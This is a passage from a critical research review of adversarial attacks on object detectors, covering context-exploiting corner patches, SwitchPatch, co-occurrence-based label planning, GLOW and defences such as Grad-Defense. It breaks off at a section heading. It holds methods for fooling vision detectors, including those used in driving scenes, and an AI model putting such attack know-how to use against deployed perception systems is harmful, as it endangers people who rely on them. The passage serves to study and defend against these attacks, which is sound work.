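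The adversarial patch lowered the average precision of the class under attack from 76.0 to 55.4, averaged over the 20 classes. A plain white patch, random noise and an out-of-context patch all left it between 75.9 and 76.3, so covering the corner does not by itself lower precision. Saha and colleagues also discarded false detections at the patch, because a patch that produced dozens of false train detections could lower the score without hiding a real train.

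They then computed universal patches, one per class, on half of the images and tested them on the other half. The clean scores differ slightly between the two experiments because the test images differ.

| Class under attack | Clean | Patch computed per image | Clean, held-out half | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 83.3 | 48.0 | 87.6 | 42.1 |
| Aeroplane | 75.1 | 40.9 | 79.3 | 29.7 |
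| Car | 79.9 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 60.3 |
| Person | 75.6 | 59.9 | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| Dining table | 76.3 | 71.3 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 76.0 | 55.4 | 76.9 | 56.2 |

Oddly, the universal patches did as much damage on average as patches fitted to a single image. The per-image attack probably needed more than its 250 steps, since the universal patches had 100 passes through the training images with ten steps on each.

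Saha and colleagues call this a "blindness attack", which seems too strong for a detector whose average precision is still 55. But average precision may also understate the effect. Their evaluation kept every box with a confidence above 0.005, so the "person" box at 0.045 still counts as a detection and lowers the score only if false detections now rank above it. An ordinary threshold of 0.5 would remove the box, but they don't report the share of objects that would disappear at such a threshold.

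The paper also states that the patch does not affect detection of other classes, but its tables give average precision only for the class under attack. The loss has no term to preserve detection of the other classes either, so it is still unclear how selective the patch is.

Smaller patches did much less damage. The mean fell only to 66.8 with a patch of 75 by 75 pixels, and to 73.8 with one of 50 by 50 pixels. The smallest patch had a quarter of the area of the full-size patch and did about a ninth of the damage.

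Corner patches also achieved other attack goals. A patch aimed at objectness lowered the mean to 58.5. Objectness was slightly harder to attack than the class probability, even with 2,000 steps per image, although Choi and Tian found it by far the weakest part of YOLOv4. Relabelling was harder still. Saha and colleagues took images without the target class, changed all the true labels to that class, and measured how well the detector's output agreed with the false labels. The attack raised this score from 0 to 18.6.

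Universal patches lowered average precision on KITTI's driving scenes from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The detector had been trained on PASCAL VOC, which explains its low scores on images without patches.

### Training a detector to rely less on context

If the patch works through implicit context, a detector that uses less context should resist it. Saha and colleagues tried several ways of building such a detector and computed new universal patches against each version.

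The bluntest way to limit the detector's use of context was to replace all the filters in the later layers with 1×1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring cells, so the receptive field stops growing. The main proposal, Grad-Defense, keeps the architecture and adds a term to the training loss. For each detection, it calculates how strongly the confidence depends on the features at every location in an intermediate layer, scales these values so they add up to 1, and rewards the share inside the bounding box. If 70 per cent of the influence comes from inside the box, the added loss is −0.7, and the best possible value is −1. A third method trained YOLOv2 on images with objects pasted in from other images, so that the surroundings no longer predicted the object reliably.

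| Detector | Clean | With universal patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Trained on pasted objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| 1×1 filters in later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |

The 1×1 detector gives the clearest evidence of how the attack works, because the patch has no effect once the receptive field is small. The detector also lost 17.3 points on clean images, but this drop can't be attributed to lost context alone, because the change also reduces the network's capacity and a large object may no longer fit inside the receptive field.

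Grad-Defense lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points and nearly halved the accuracy lost to the attack. For the per-image attack, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and raised the score under attack from 55.4 to 61.3. Some classes changed more than the average. On clean images, accuracy fell by 5.1 points for potted plants and rose by 2.5 for buses.

Such a small reduction in accuracy could mean that YOLOv2 barely needs context, or that Grad-Defense only partly removed its use of context. The remaining drop of 11 points under attack favours the second explanation. The added loss measures influence on ordinary training images, where the corner may matter very little, and an optimised patch can push the features far outside the range seen in training. The receptive fields of the intermediate features can also extend beyond the box.

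Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, did worse than no defence. A version with 2,000 steps per patch took almost six days and scored 64.0 on clean images and 41.6 under attack.

Defences that treat the patch as a visible anomaly failed once the attack took them into account. A separate network recognised 98 per cent of patched images, but only 6 per cent after Saha and colleagues optimised the patches to evade it too. The new patches were almost as damaging to the detector as the originals. Blurring the image raised the detector's score under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but the score fell to 53.3 when they computed the patches with the blur in place.

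### Other attacks on the surroundings

*Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) also leaves the object's own pixels unchanged and perturbs only the area around it. The attack worked better when the perturbations were larger or closer to the target. Saha and colleagues also found that larger patches worked better, but they kept their patch in one place and so did not test distance. *Attack Anything* (2024), which covers background attacks more generally, stresses that they barely affect human recognition.

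"Contextual" can also describe the loss rather than the location of the perturbation. Zhang, Zhou and Li (2020), in *Contextual Adversarial Attacks For Object Detection*, argue that attacks on the classification and box losses are suboptimal because they ignore contextual information. Their method, contextual adversarial perturbation, attacks that information and doesn't need the true labels. With an additional loss for the background, it lowered mAP and recall to almost zero on PASCAL VOC and COCO.

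This attack targets implicit context, since it aims to ruin the detections rather than produce a list of labels that fit together. The corner patch is stronger evidence that detectors depend on context. TOG's vanishing attack also brought YOLOv3's score close to zero without any contextual term, so a near-zero score isn't evidence of what the term contributes.

### SwitchPatch

Saha and colleagues perturbed only the object's surroundings. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead perturbed the object itself, a stop sign that they pasted into photographs. They optimised the perturbation so that the detector would normally find the sign but miss it when an unperturbed frisbee was nearby. An attempt counted as a success only if both conditions held.

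On COCO images the attack succeeded in 85.4 per cent of attempts on YOLOv3, 87.9 per cent on YOLOv5 and 69.9 per cent on EfficientDet, another convolutional detector. Making the frisbee restore a hidden sign worked about as often. Making the frisbee switch the output between a false label and no detection succeeded in only 42 to 54 per cent of attempts.

Jiang and colleagues report that the rest of the background matters too. They describe the perturbation as more sensitive to the background than conventional ones, so they varied the background during optimisation. They found that some background content was "very critical" to success even though it should have been irrelevant. They don't isolate this effect, but their two sets of photographs allow a rough comparison. On EfficientDet, the success rate was 69.9 per cent on COCO images and 84.3 per cent on BDD-100K, a collection of driving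 scenes. On YOLOv5, the two rates were almost the same.

In tests with real objects, the effect faded quickly as the second object moved away from the sign. On YOLOv5 the hiding rate was 95.5 per cent when the two were 0 to 5 centimetres apart and 51.5 per cent at 15 to 20 centimetres, and the effect was negligible beyond 30 centimetres. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the second object's position varied too little during optimisation and because the receptive field is limited. The first explanation seems more likely, since a patch in the corner of an image can affect objects far away.

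Similar tests on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, used three networks, two of them attention-based. On city street scenes, the sign's label switched as intended in 90.2 and 91.0 per cent of attempts on the attention-based networks and in 92.1 per cent on the convolutional one. These percentages are approximate at best, because several entries in the same table show a higher rate for meeting both conditions than for meeting one of them, which is impossible. They still suggest that attention offers no protection, though none of the networks was a detection transformer.

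Whether distant pixels affect a prediction depends on whether the architecture mixes information across the image, as the 1×1 version of YOLOv2 shows. Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that context can affect the prediction of any nonlinear model trained end to end, but this claim is too broad. R-CNN's region classifier is nonlinear, yet pixels outside a region have no effect on its scores.

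### Whether detectors learn what belongs together

The corner patch and SwitchPatch both show that detectors use implicit context, but neither shows that a detector has learned which objects belong together. The optimisation created the link between the frisbee and the missing stop sign, using whatever influence the frisbee's pixels had on the sign's features, and nothing in everyday photographs makes that link. An out-of-context patch in the corner should disrupt a detector that relies on plausible scenes, but it lowered YOLOv2's mean score by only 0.1 points.

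The differences between classes are more suggestive. Trains, aeroplanes and birds, which usually appear against tracks or sky, lost 31 to 35 points to the per-image patch, but dining tables, which also have typical surroundings, lost only 5. The best evidence is probably the detector trained on pasted objects. When the surroundings no longer predicted the object in training, the patch did about a quarter of the usual damage, so at least some of the influence seems to come from learned associations between objects and their surroundings. This detector also scored lower on clean images, which makes the comparison less certain.

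An attack can exploit implicit context and still pass a check on explicit context. Suppose a corner patch hides the person in a scene with a car, a person and a bicycle. A check that tests only whether each pair of detected classes has appeared together in training images will accept "car, bicycle", because that pair was already in the original list. Hiding an object never creates a new pair, but relabelling the person as a boat creates two, "car, boat" and "boat, bicycle", and the check may reject either of them.

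## Choosing new labels that fit together

A false label can form an implausible pair with the label of a neighbouring object, so an attacker can plan the whole list of detections in advance and relabel the neighbours too. To make this plan, the attacker can learn from ordinary training images which classes appear together and how large and how far apart the objects usually are.

Two papers with several researchers in common use these statistics to plan attacks. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* uses helper objects to make the detector more likely to give the victim the false label. In the other paper, Cai and colleagues choose labels so that the finished list also passes a separate consistency test.

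### Co-occurrence, distance and size

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* describes context with three graphs. Each class is a node, and the edge from class i to class j holds a statistic about objects of class j in images that contain class i. In practice, each graph is a table with one row and one column per class.

For the co-occurrence graph, let nᵢⱼ be the number of times that objects of classes i and j appear together in the training images. Dividing by the total for the row gives

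pᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ

so every row adds up to 1. The counts are symmetric but the shares are not. In the matrix that Cai and colleagues print for the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images, "person" makes up 72 per cent of the bicycle row, while "bicycle" makes up 6 per cent of the person row.

The earlier paper defines pᵢⱼ as the probability that an image containing class i also contains class j, but the formula gives class j's share of all pairings that involve class i. In the dining-table row, 46 per cent of pairings are with a chair, but the share of dining-table photographs that contain a chair could be much higher. Classes that come in groups also pair with themselves. "Sheep", for example, makes up 86 per cent of its own row.

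The distance graph records how far apart the centres of two boxes are, as a fraction of the image diagonal:

dᵢⱼ = √[(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²] / L, with L = √(H² + W²)

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the centre of the first object's box, and H and W are the image's height and width. Dividing by L makes images of different sizes comparable. The size graph does the same for the second object's height and width, hⱼ/L and wⱼ/L. Both graphs keep the full distribution of values for each pair of classes.

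### Sampling labels for the helpers

Suppose a detector finds m objects with labels x₁ to xₘ, and the attacker wants to change x₁ to x₁′. A plan that ignores context is [x₁′, x₂, …, xₘ]. A context-aware plan is [x₁′, x₂′, …, xₙ′], where n can be larger than m because the attacker may invent objects.

The paper's main example is a photograph with two birds, in which the attacker wants the lower bird to become a table. The upper bird is the first candidate for a helper. Its new label comes from a random draw, weighted by the target label's row in the co-occurrence matrix. In the matrix of Cai and colleagues, the dining-table row is as follows:

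| Class | Share of the dining-table row |
|---|---|
| Chair | 46% |
| Person | 34% |
| Bottle | 8% |
| Dining table | 4% |
| Potted plant | 4% |
| Sofa | 2% |
| TV monitor | 1% |
| Bird and all other classes | 0% (rounded) |

In the example, the upper bird becomes a chair, and the attacker invents a second chair near the false table. Two independent draws from this row would produce two chairs 21 per cent of the time, and one chair and one person 31 per cent of the time.

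Each helper's label depends only on the target label. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* compares this to the assumption behind a naive Bayes classifier and justifies it by the amount of data needed to model whole sets of labels. As a result, two helpers may not fit together. If the target label is "person", the helpers drawn could be a motorbike and a dining table. Both appear with people, but the printed matrix records no pairing between them.

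The sampling is also less varied than it sounds. Averaged over the other 19 VOC classes as targets, about 36 per cent of each row belongs to the target class itself and 35 per cent to "person". Roughly seven in ten helper labels would therefore repeat the target or add a person to the scene. In one of the paper's examples, the attack makes the detector label a person as a bird and report a second bird that isn't there.

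### Inventing helpers and adding them one at a time

The attacker relabels existing objects first and invents new ones only if the plan requires more helpers than the image contains. An invented helper gets the mean distance and mean size for its pair of classes. In a made-up example, the image is 500 by 375 pixels, so its diagonal is 625 pixels, and chairs are on average 0.20 diagonals from a table, 0.24 diagonals high and 0.16 wide. The attacker would then place the invented chair's centre 125 pixels from the false table's centre and make its box 150 pixels high and 100 wide.

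The distance graph doesn't include direction, so any point on a circle around the table would satisfy it, including one that puts the chair in the air above the table. Using the mean is also crude, because if small chairs in the background and large ones in front are both common, their average size may match neither.

The attack starts with no helpers. For the birds, the first plan changes only the lower bird to a table. The attacker computes the perturbation with TOG's loss and submits the image to the unseen detector. If the detector doesn't report a table there, the second plan also changes the upper bird to a chair, and the third adds the invented chair. The attacker uses the detector's output only to decide whether to stop. With a limit of five helpers, the attack needs at most six queries.

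An attempt succeeds if the detector reports the target label in a box that overlaps the victim at an IoU above 0.3. Success doesn't depend on whether the whole scene is plausible, so helpers matter only if they make the victim easier to relabel. The first few helpers raise the success rate considerably, but the gains level off at four to five. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* suggests that too many helpers could weaken the effect on the victim, because a fixed perturbation budget has to cover more changes.

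The levelling off is weak evidence for that explanation. The attack stops at its first success, so allowing another helper can only add successes, and the curve cannot fall even if the fifth helper is harmful. Each additional helper also gives the attack another attempt with a new perturbation. Helpers with random labels and positions produced much of the same improvement on unseen detectors, so only part of the gain comes from the scene statistics.

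### Testing whether every pair of labels fits

Cai and colleagues make the attacker's task harder by allowing no queries and by assuming that the detector passes its list of labels to a program that compares it with a co-occurrence graph. In its simplest form, this graph has an edge between two classes if they appear together in at least one training image. A list is context-consistent if its labels form a fully connected subgraph, meaning that every pair of different labels has an edge. A list with six different labels contains 15 pairs, and it fails the test if any of them lacks an edge.

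One photograph contains two chairs and a dining table, according to its attack plan, and the attacker wants the detector to label one chair as a dog. An attack with randomly chosen labels produces "dog, bus, bird", which fails. The planned attack changes the labels of both chairs to "dog" and the table's to "person", which passes.

The test is lenient because it checks only whether each pair of classes appears together, not how often. The VOC matrix has an edge between aeroplanes and sheep, presumably because of a few unusual photographs, and both have edges to cars. "Aeroplane, car, sheep" therefore passes even if no training image contains all three. Cai and colleagues overlook this when they infer that the combination "person, water, boat" appears in the training data because all three classes are connected to each other.

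An attacker who doesn't care about realism can also pass the test easily. "Person" has an edge to each of the other 19 VOC classes, so a plan that relabels every helper as a person passes with any target label. Giving every object the target label also works, because a plan with only one class has no conflicting labels.

The test keeps an edge only if the pair's count is above a threshold η, so a higher η makes the test stricter. With η = 5, a pair that appears five times or fewer counts as impossible, and genuine photographs with rare combinations would fail. All training images pass when η is 0, but some may fail at higher values.

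Cai and colleagues don't report how the results change with the threshold η, although at least one of their successful attacks depends on a rare pair of labels, bicycle and TV monitor. The attack changes a sofa's label to bicycle and a chair's to person, and leaves a TV monitor's label unchanged. Bicycles make up only 1 per cent of the TV-monitor row, so a moderately high threshold might have exposed the attack.

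### The perturbation success probability matrix

Many plans can pass the test for the same image, but some are much harder to carry out than others. For example, it may be easy to make a detector label a dog as a sheep but hard to make it label the dog as a bus. Cai and colleagues therefore measure in advance how often the attack can change an object's label from class i to class j, and store these rates in a perturbation success probability matrix, M(i, j). The rates hold only for the surrogate detector (or group of detectors), perturbation budget and attack algorithm used to measure them.

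They list three rules for choosing among consistent plans. The attacker can maximise the success probability of each change separately, the average over all changes, or the lowest probability in the plan. For simplicity, they use the first. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Give the victim object the target label t.
2. Collect all classes whose co-occurrence count with t is above η.
3. For each remaining object, choose the class in that set with the highest success probability.

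An object may keep its original label if that label is in the set. The attack makes an exception for objects that overlap the victim with an IoU of at least 0.3. It gives them the target label too, because changing them to a different label made the attack less successful.

The printed algorithm compares each helper with the target label but not with the other helpers, so it can produce a list that fails the subgraph test, even though Cai and colleagues describe its plans as context-consistent by construction. Their experiments may well have compared helpers with each other, since they describe the random version of the attack as drawing from the set of consistent plans.

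### A worked example

An invented street scene shows how the test, the threshold and the selection rules interact. The image contains a bus, a car and a bicycle, and the attacker wants the bus to become a boat. The classes have these co-occurrence counts:

| | Boat | Person | Bird | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 90 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Person | 120 | 500 | 25 | 300 | 200 |
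| Bird | 40 | 25 | 80 | 3 | 0 |
| Car | 30 | 300 | 3 | 400 | 60 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 200 | 0 | 60 | 70 |

Changing only the bus gives "boat, car, bicycle", which fails because boats and bicycles have a count of 0. The boat row allows the helpers to be boats, people, birds or cars. The attacker has measured these success probabilities on the surrogate:

| Original object | To boat | To person | To bird | To car |
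|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Bicycle | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The car's 0.95 is the probability that it keeps its label despite the perturbation. Every plan has to change the bus's label to boat, so the probability that this change succeeds doesn't affect the choice of plan.

The printed algorithm keeps the car's label and changes the bicycle's to bird, because 0.95 and 0.80 are the highest values in their rows. This gives the list "boat, car, bird". With η = 0, the list passes because cars and birds have appeared together three times. Raising η to 5 removes the edge between car and bird, so the list fails even though each helper's label is still compatible with boat.

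If the attacker applies the full test with η = 5, the two remaining rules disagree:

| Plan for car and bicycle | Final list | Passes at η = 5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays, bicycle to bird | boat, car, bird | No | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Car stays, bicycle to person | boat, car, person | Yes | 0.775 | 0.60 |
| Car to boat, bicycle to bird | boat, boat, bird | Yes | 0.75 | 0.70 |

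Under the average rule, the car keeps its label and the bicycle becomes a person. Under the lowest-value rule, the car becomes a second boat and the bicycle becomes a bird. Maximising each probability separately no longer identifies a plan, because the best label for the bicycle depends on the label chosen for the car. The printed algorithm has no such dependence, so the same plan would satisfy all three rules there.

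### Results without queries

Cai and colleagues tested the method on their 500 VOC images, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Their fooling rate counts a relabelled victim only if the full list of detected labels also passes the consistency test. With a perturbation budget of 50, the rates were:

| Attack plan | Faster R-CNN (white-box) | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
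| Context-agnostic (random labels) | 34.0% | 29.0% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| Consistent, chosen at random | 90.0% | 46.6% | 52.2% | 54.0% |
| Consistent, chosen with the success matrix | 92.6% | 51.2% | 61.6% | 56.8% |

Much of the jump from 34.0 to 90.0 per cent follows from the definition of success, so it doesn't prove that context makes the perturbation more effective. An attack with random labels can turn the victim into the intended class and still count as a failure because two of its helpers don't belong together. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better perturbation and how much from a better choice of labels.

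In the co-occurrence matrix, at least 88 of the 190 possible pairs of different VOC classes have an edge, and rounding may hide a few more. Two labels drawn at random, which may be the same, therefore pass the co-occurrence check about half the time, and longer lists pass less often. So a fooling rate of about a third is plausible even if the perturbation almost always works.

The results at other budgets fit this explanation. On Faster R-CNN, the context-agnostic rate stays between 30.4 and 36.8 per cent at all five budgets from 10 to 50, while the rate for random consistent plans rises from 65.2 per cent at a budget of 10 to about 90 per cent at 30 and above. A larger budget helps the attacker produce the planned labels, but this helps little if the plan fails the test.

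The context-agnostic attack is also an unusually weak baseline, because it relabels the other objects at random instead of leaving them alone. In the same experiments, the few-query attack starts by changing only the victim, which succeeds in 60.0 per cent of attempts on Faster R-CNN. Planning the helpers raises this by 30 percentage points, a more informative comparison than the 56-point gap in the table.

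On RetinaNet, the gap between random labels and random consistent plans is only 17.6 points. Plans with random labels lose 5 points when moved to this detector, while random consistent plans lose 43. Perhaps many of the random helper labels never appear on an unfamiliar detector, so the test detects fewer clashes.

The success matrix contributes much less than consistency does. It raised the VOC fooling rate in 38 of 40 comparisons, which covered five budgets, four detectors and two surrogates (Faster R-CNN and Libra R-CNN). The average gain was 2.4 points, or about 12 images out of 500. The comparisons reuse the same images, so they are not independent evidence, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be chance. Rates measured on one detector also help on others, which is mildly surprising.

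On 500 COCO images with the same budget of 50, the three kinds of plan succeeded in 55.2, 82.2 and 85.0 per cent of attempts on Faster R-CNN, and in 23.8, 29.8 and 34.0 per cent on RetinaNet. The context-agnostic attack does much better on Faster R-CNN than it did on VOC, even though COCO is the harder dataset for detectors. This is probably because the test accepts any combination seen even once, and COCO's much larger training set contains more odd combinations, so more random lists pass.

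Cai and colleagues also saved the perturbed VOC images as JPEG files at a quality of 95, a light compression that can remove fine pixel patterns. With the success matrix and a budget of 50, the RetinaNet rate fell from 51.2 to 42.8 per cent. With a budget of 10, it fell by about a third, from 23.2 to 15.6 per cent. Cai and colleagues conclude that JPEG compression fails as a defence, a claim that seems too strong for the smaller budget.

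Their examples of failure, all on RetinaNet with a budget of 10, have little to do with consistency. In one image, the attack was meant to turn a dog, a sofa and a cat into boats and leave a person unchanged. The sofa became a boat, but the dog and the cat vanished. The remaining labels, person and boat, pass the consistency test, but the attack failed because the dog was the victim and did not become a boat. In another image, a horse became a sheep instead of a cat.

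### How little the test demands

*GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later compared the planner from *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* with an attack that gives every object the target label. Its combined measure of success was similar, requiring the target label on the victim and a list with no unseen pairs. On COCO images with a budget of 10, the same-label attack succeeded in 58 to 72 per cent of attempts on Faster R-CNN, depending on how unrelated the target label was to the scene. The planner succeeded in 55 to 68 per cent. When the perturbations were transferred to DETR, the same-label attack was again slightly more successful, at 9 to 20 per cent compared with 7 to 17 per cent for the planner.

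In pairwise comparisons with the hardest target labels, three annotators judged the planner's scenes more realistic than the same-label scenes 73 per cent of the time on COCO and 63 per cent on VOC. They saw only labelled boxes, with a similar real layout for reference, so they were judging the arrangement rather than the image quality.

Bao and colleagues object that co-occurrence doesn't capture a scene's layout or how many objects of one kind are believable. Ten stop signs in a picture, for example, would be less believable than ten apples. Cai and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that their context model leaves out relative size, location and the relationship between objects and background. The earlier attack used distances and sizes to place invented helpers, but the zero-query algorithm uses neither and relabels only objects already in the image.

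### What the attacker has to know

The zero-query attacker needs no access to the unseen detector, but Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the defender's data and has the same context model as the defender. They admit that this is rarely true in practice, where the two sides may have overlapping but different sets of labels. If the defender's detector has no "boat" class, for example, a plan that relies on that label cannot succeed.

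Their experiments satisfy these assumptions almost perfectly. All four detectors come from the same software library and were trained on the same COCO images, and in the VOC tests they all return only the 20 VOC labels. Cai and colleagues leave tests with mismatched labels or statistics to future work.

Not knowing the exact data may be a minor obstacle for everyday photographs. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* compared the co-occurrence matrices of VOC and COCO for the 20 classes they share and found an average correlation of 0.90 between corresponding rows. The large "person" entries in most rows probably explain part of that correlation. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the same rare pairs appear in both datasets, and the zero-threshold test depends on those pairs. Statistics from everyday photographs would be a poorer guide to images from a factory or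 warehouse.

The success matrix takes the most computation. The co-occurrence matrix depends only on the dataset, but an attacker has to measure the success matrix again for every surrogate and every perturbation budget. COCO's 80 classes give 6,320 ordered pairs of different labels. With 50 trials per pair, an arbitrary but modest number, an attacker would need 316,000 attacks for one surrogate at one budget. On VOC, that kind of preparation improved results by an average of 2.4 points over a consistent plan chosen at random.

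## How attacks on several objects differ from attacks on one

An attacker may relabel a chair as a dog and also change the table beside it so that the scene looks plausible. Other attackers may have several false objects as their goal, such as two elephants on a street. In both cases, one perturbation must make all the changes using the same pixels, and under a strict success test the attack fails if any change fails.

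### Competition for pixels

The usual perturbation budget limits each pixel value separately, so changing the pixels on one object doesn't reduce how much an attacker can change those on another. With a budget of 10, an attacker can change every pixel value on both a car and a distant bus by 10. Attacking one object can interfere with attacking the other only at pixels that affect both detections, but these may make up most of the image because modern detectors have wide receptive fields.

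Suppose an attacker wants to relabel a person and a bicycle and adds the two losses. For one pixel value between the two objects, the gradient is −0.3 for the person's loss and +0.5 for the bicycle's. The sum is +0.2, so projected gradient descent lowers the value by a full step, say 2. To a first approximation, this lowers the bicycle's loss by 1.0 and raises the person's by 0.6. An attack on the person alone would raise the pixel value instead.

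When an attack limits the perturbation's L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), all the targeted objects share one budget. Five objects in separate parts of the image could then each receive a perturbation with 1/√5, or about 45 per cent, of the L2 norm available to an attack on one object.

Attacks rely heavily on pixels outside the objects. When Li, Xu and colleagues confined a PGD attack to the objects in aerial photographs, the detector's mAP under attack rose from 10.0 to 54.4 (*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, 2023). Yin and colleagues also had less success when they perturbed only the victim's box. If an attack on one object needs the surrounding pixels, attacks on its neighbours will often need the same ones.

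Conflicts are probably worst where boxes overlap. If an attack aims to relabel a person as a boat and the bicycle they are riding as a bird, nearly the same pixels have to support both labels. Giving both objects the same label avoids this, but non-maximum suppression then deletes one of the two "boat" boxes if they overlap enough. This is a problem if the attack needs exactly two boats, but not if it only needs a plausible scene.

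Objects with more candidate boxes can also get a larger share of the attack. A bus in the foreground might have 95 candidate boxes and a distant pedestrian five. If the loss adds up all 100, the bus dominates the gradient. Li and colleagues avoid this by choosing about the same number of candidates for each object, five for their overlap with the true box and five for their class scores, and tracking them from step to step. Their attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 51.0 to 1.5, while DAG and TOG's vanishing attack each lowered it to 3.3. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of treating objects equally, because their method also attacks the boxes' shape and position and has no fixed pixel budget.

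*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an attack on several detectors at once that measures the angle between gradients and uses projection to remove the parts that oppose each other. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) partly conflict. Projection turns the first into (1.5, 1.5), which is at a right angle to the second, so a small step along it no longer works against the second goal. The same arithmetic would apply to the gradients for two objects in one image.

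A single attack can also pursue different kinds of goals. *GLST* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that share their perception data. The attack perturbs the shared features instead of the pixels. Under a single size limit, the perturbation lowers the confidence of real objects in some regions and produces false ones in others, while an extra term keeps the most confident detections looking normal.

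### The odds of joint success

If n changes succeed independently, each with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. With five changes, as with the five boxes around the stop sign, all succeed 59 per cent of the time if each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of the time if each succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Extra objects therefore moderately reduce the success rate of a strong attack but severely reduce that of a weak one, such as a perturbation transferred to an unfamiliar detector.

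Without assuming independence, if five changes each succeed on 90 per cent of images, all five can succeed together on anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. The joint rate is 90 per cent if all the failures fall on the same images, and 50 per cent if no image has more than one failure. If each change succeeds on 50 per cent of images, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent.

In practice, success on one object can make success on another more or less likely. The detections in an image come from the same features, and some images are probably easy to attack throughout, so successes would tend to occur together. Conflicting gradients make joint success less likely. *ContextShift* (2026) suggests another way one change could interfere with another. Altering an object or its surroundings in COCO images made a range of detectors miss more objects, while false detections stayed fairly stable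 or fell. Relabelling an object's neighbours might therefore make the object vanish when the attacker wanted to give it a new label. But the alterations tested, such as replacing the whole background, were far more drastic than an adversarial perturbation.

One perturbation may also be able to serve more goals than the competition between them suggests. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to many different photographs, make a classifier give each one its own chosen label. The same pixel changes have to serve every goal at once. With hundreds of thousands of pixel values to adjust, an attacker can evidently find changes that suit several goals, at least against classifiers.

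Yin and colleagues found that attacks on detectors tend to succeed less often as the number of objects in an image rises. They suspect that more objects make it harder to change the victim object while keeping all the others consistent with it. Part of the decline could come from their test, though, because an image fails it if even one detected region looks anomalous, and more objects mean more chances of that.

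### GLOW's three kinds of request

GLOW, short for "global layout aware attacks", is the most direct study of the difference between one object and several. Bao and colleagues define three kinds of request:

- **A named victim:** turn this object into a given class.
- **An unspecified victim:** make the detector report a given class somewhere in the image.
- **Several objects:** make it report a given number of objects of a class.

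The third request could mix classes, such as a monitor and a mouse. Bao and colleagues tested only pairs of the same class, because they had no reliable way to generate combinations that belong together. Their results therefore provide little evidence about giving several victims different labels.

The named victim is the largest box with a confidence above 0.85. The target label must be absent from the image. The absent classes are ranked by the average distance between their names and the names of the detected objects in a space of word vectors, where words with related meanings lie close together. The hardest labels come from the far end of this ranking. Distance in this space reflects how words are used, so it's only a rough guide to how much two objects look alike.

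### Picking the victim with a Gaussian mixture

When the attacker names only a class, GLOW looks for the existing object whose box is most typical of it. For each class, it collects all the boxes in the COCO training set and describes each by four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width, all scaled by the image size. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to these points. The score of a box x for the target class is

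w(x) = (1/Q) Σ_q π_q · N(x; μ_q, Σ_q), with Q = 5

Here μ_q and Σ_q are the centre and spread of the q-th distribution, and π_q is its weight. The score is a density, so it can be compared between boxes but isn't a probability.

Suppose the target is "traffic light" and the image contains a car low in the picture (score 0.01), a person in the middle (0.04) and a small sign near the top (0.60). GLOW chooses the sign, or both the sign and the person if the attack calls for two traffic lights. The mixture scores each box separately, so it does not account for how two traffic lights are usually placed relative to each other.

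### Copying labels from a real photograph

GLOW takes the labels of the other objects from a training image with a similar layout. It considers only images that contain the target class and gives each one a score:

s(I) = s₁(I) − λ · s₂(I), with λ = 0.5

The first part, s₁, measures how well the victim's box fits. It is the highest IoU between that box and any object of the target class in the training image, averaged over the victims if there are several. The second part, s₂, measures how poorly the remaining boxes match on average, based on differences in their coordinates and on GIoU, an extended form of IoU that also works for boxes that don't overlap.

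To find the pairs, GLOW uses Hungarian matching, which minimises the total cost over all boxes. Imagine that a car would cost 0.2 to match with training box A and 0.3 with box B, and a sign 0.3 with A and 0.9 with B. Giving the car its best match leaves the sign with B, for a total of 1.1. The other assignment costs 0.6, so the matching prefers it. (The printed formula maximises this quantity, but the text asks for the lowest cost, and only that reading fits a score that subtracts s₂.)

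A training image with s₁ = 0.70 and s₂ = 0.60 gets a score of 0.40. Another with s₁ = 0.50 and s₂ = 0.10 ranks higher, with a score of 0.45, even though its object of the target class fits the victim less well. GLOW uses the highest-scoring image that matches more than 95 per cent of the objects, copies its labels, and computes the perturbation with TOG.

Since all the labels come from one real photograph, they should pass a test of co-occurring pairs almost automatically. The numbers of objects also tend to be believable, which a co-occurrence matrix can't ensure. With several victims, however, s₁ is computed from each victim's best match separately, so both false elephants can match the same real elephant in a photograph that has only one. The method also doesn't account for how hard each label change will be to produce.

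### Results for one and two objects

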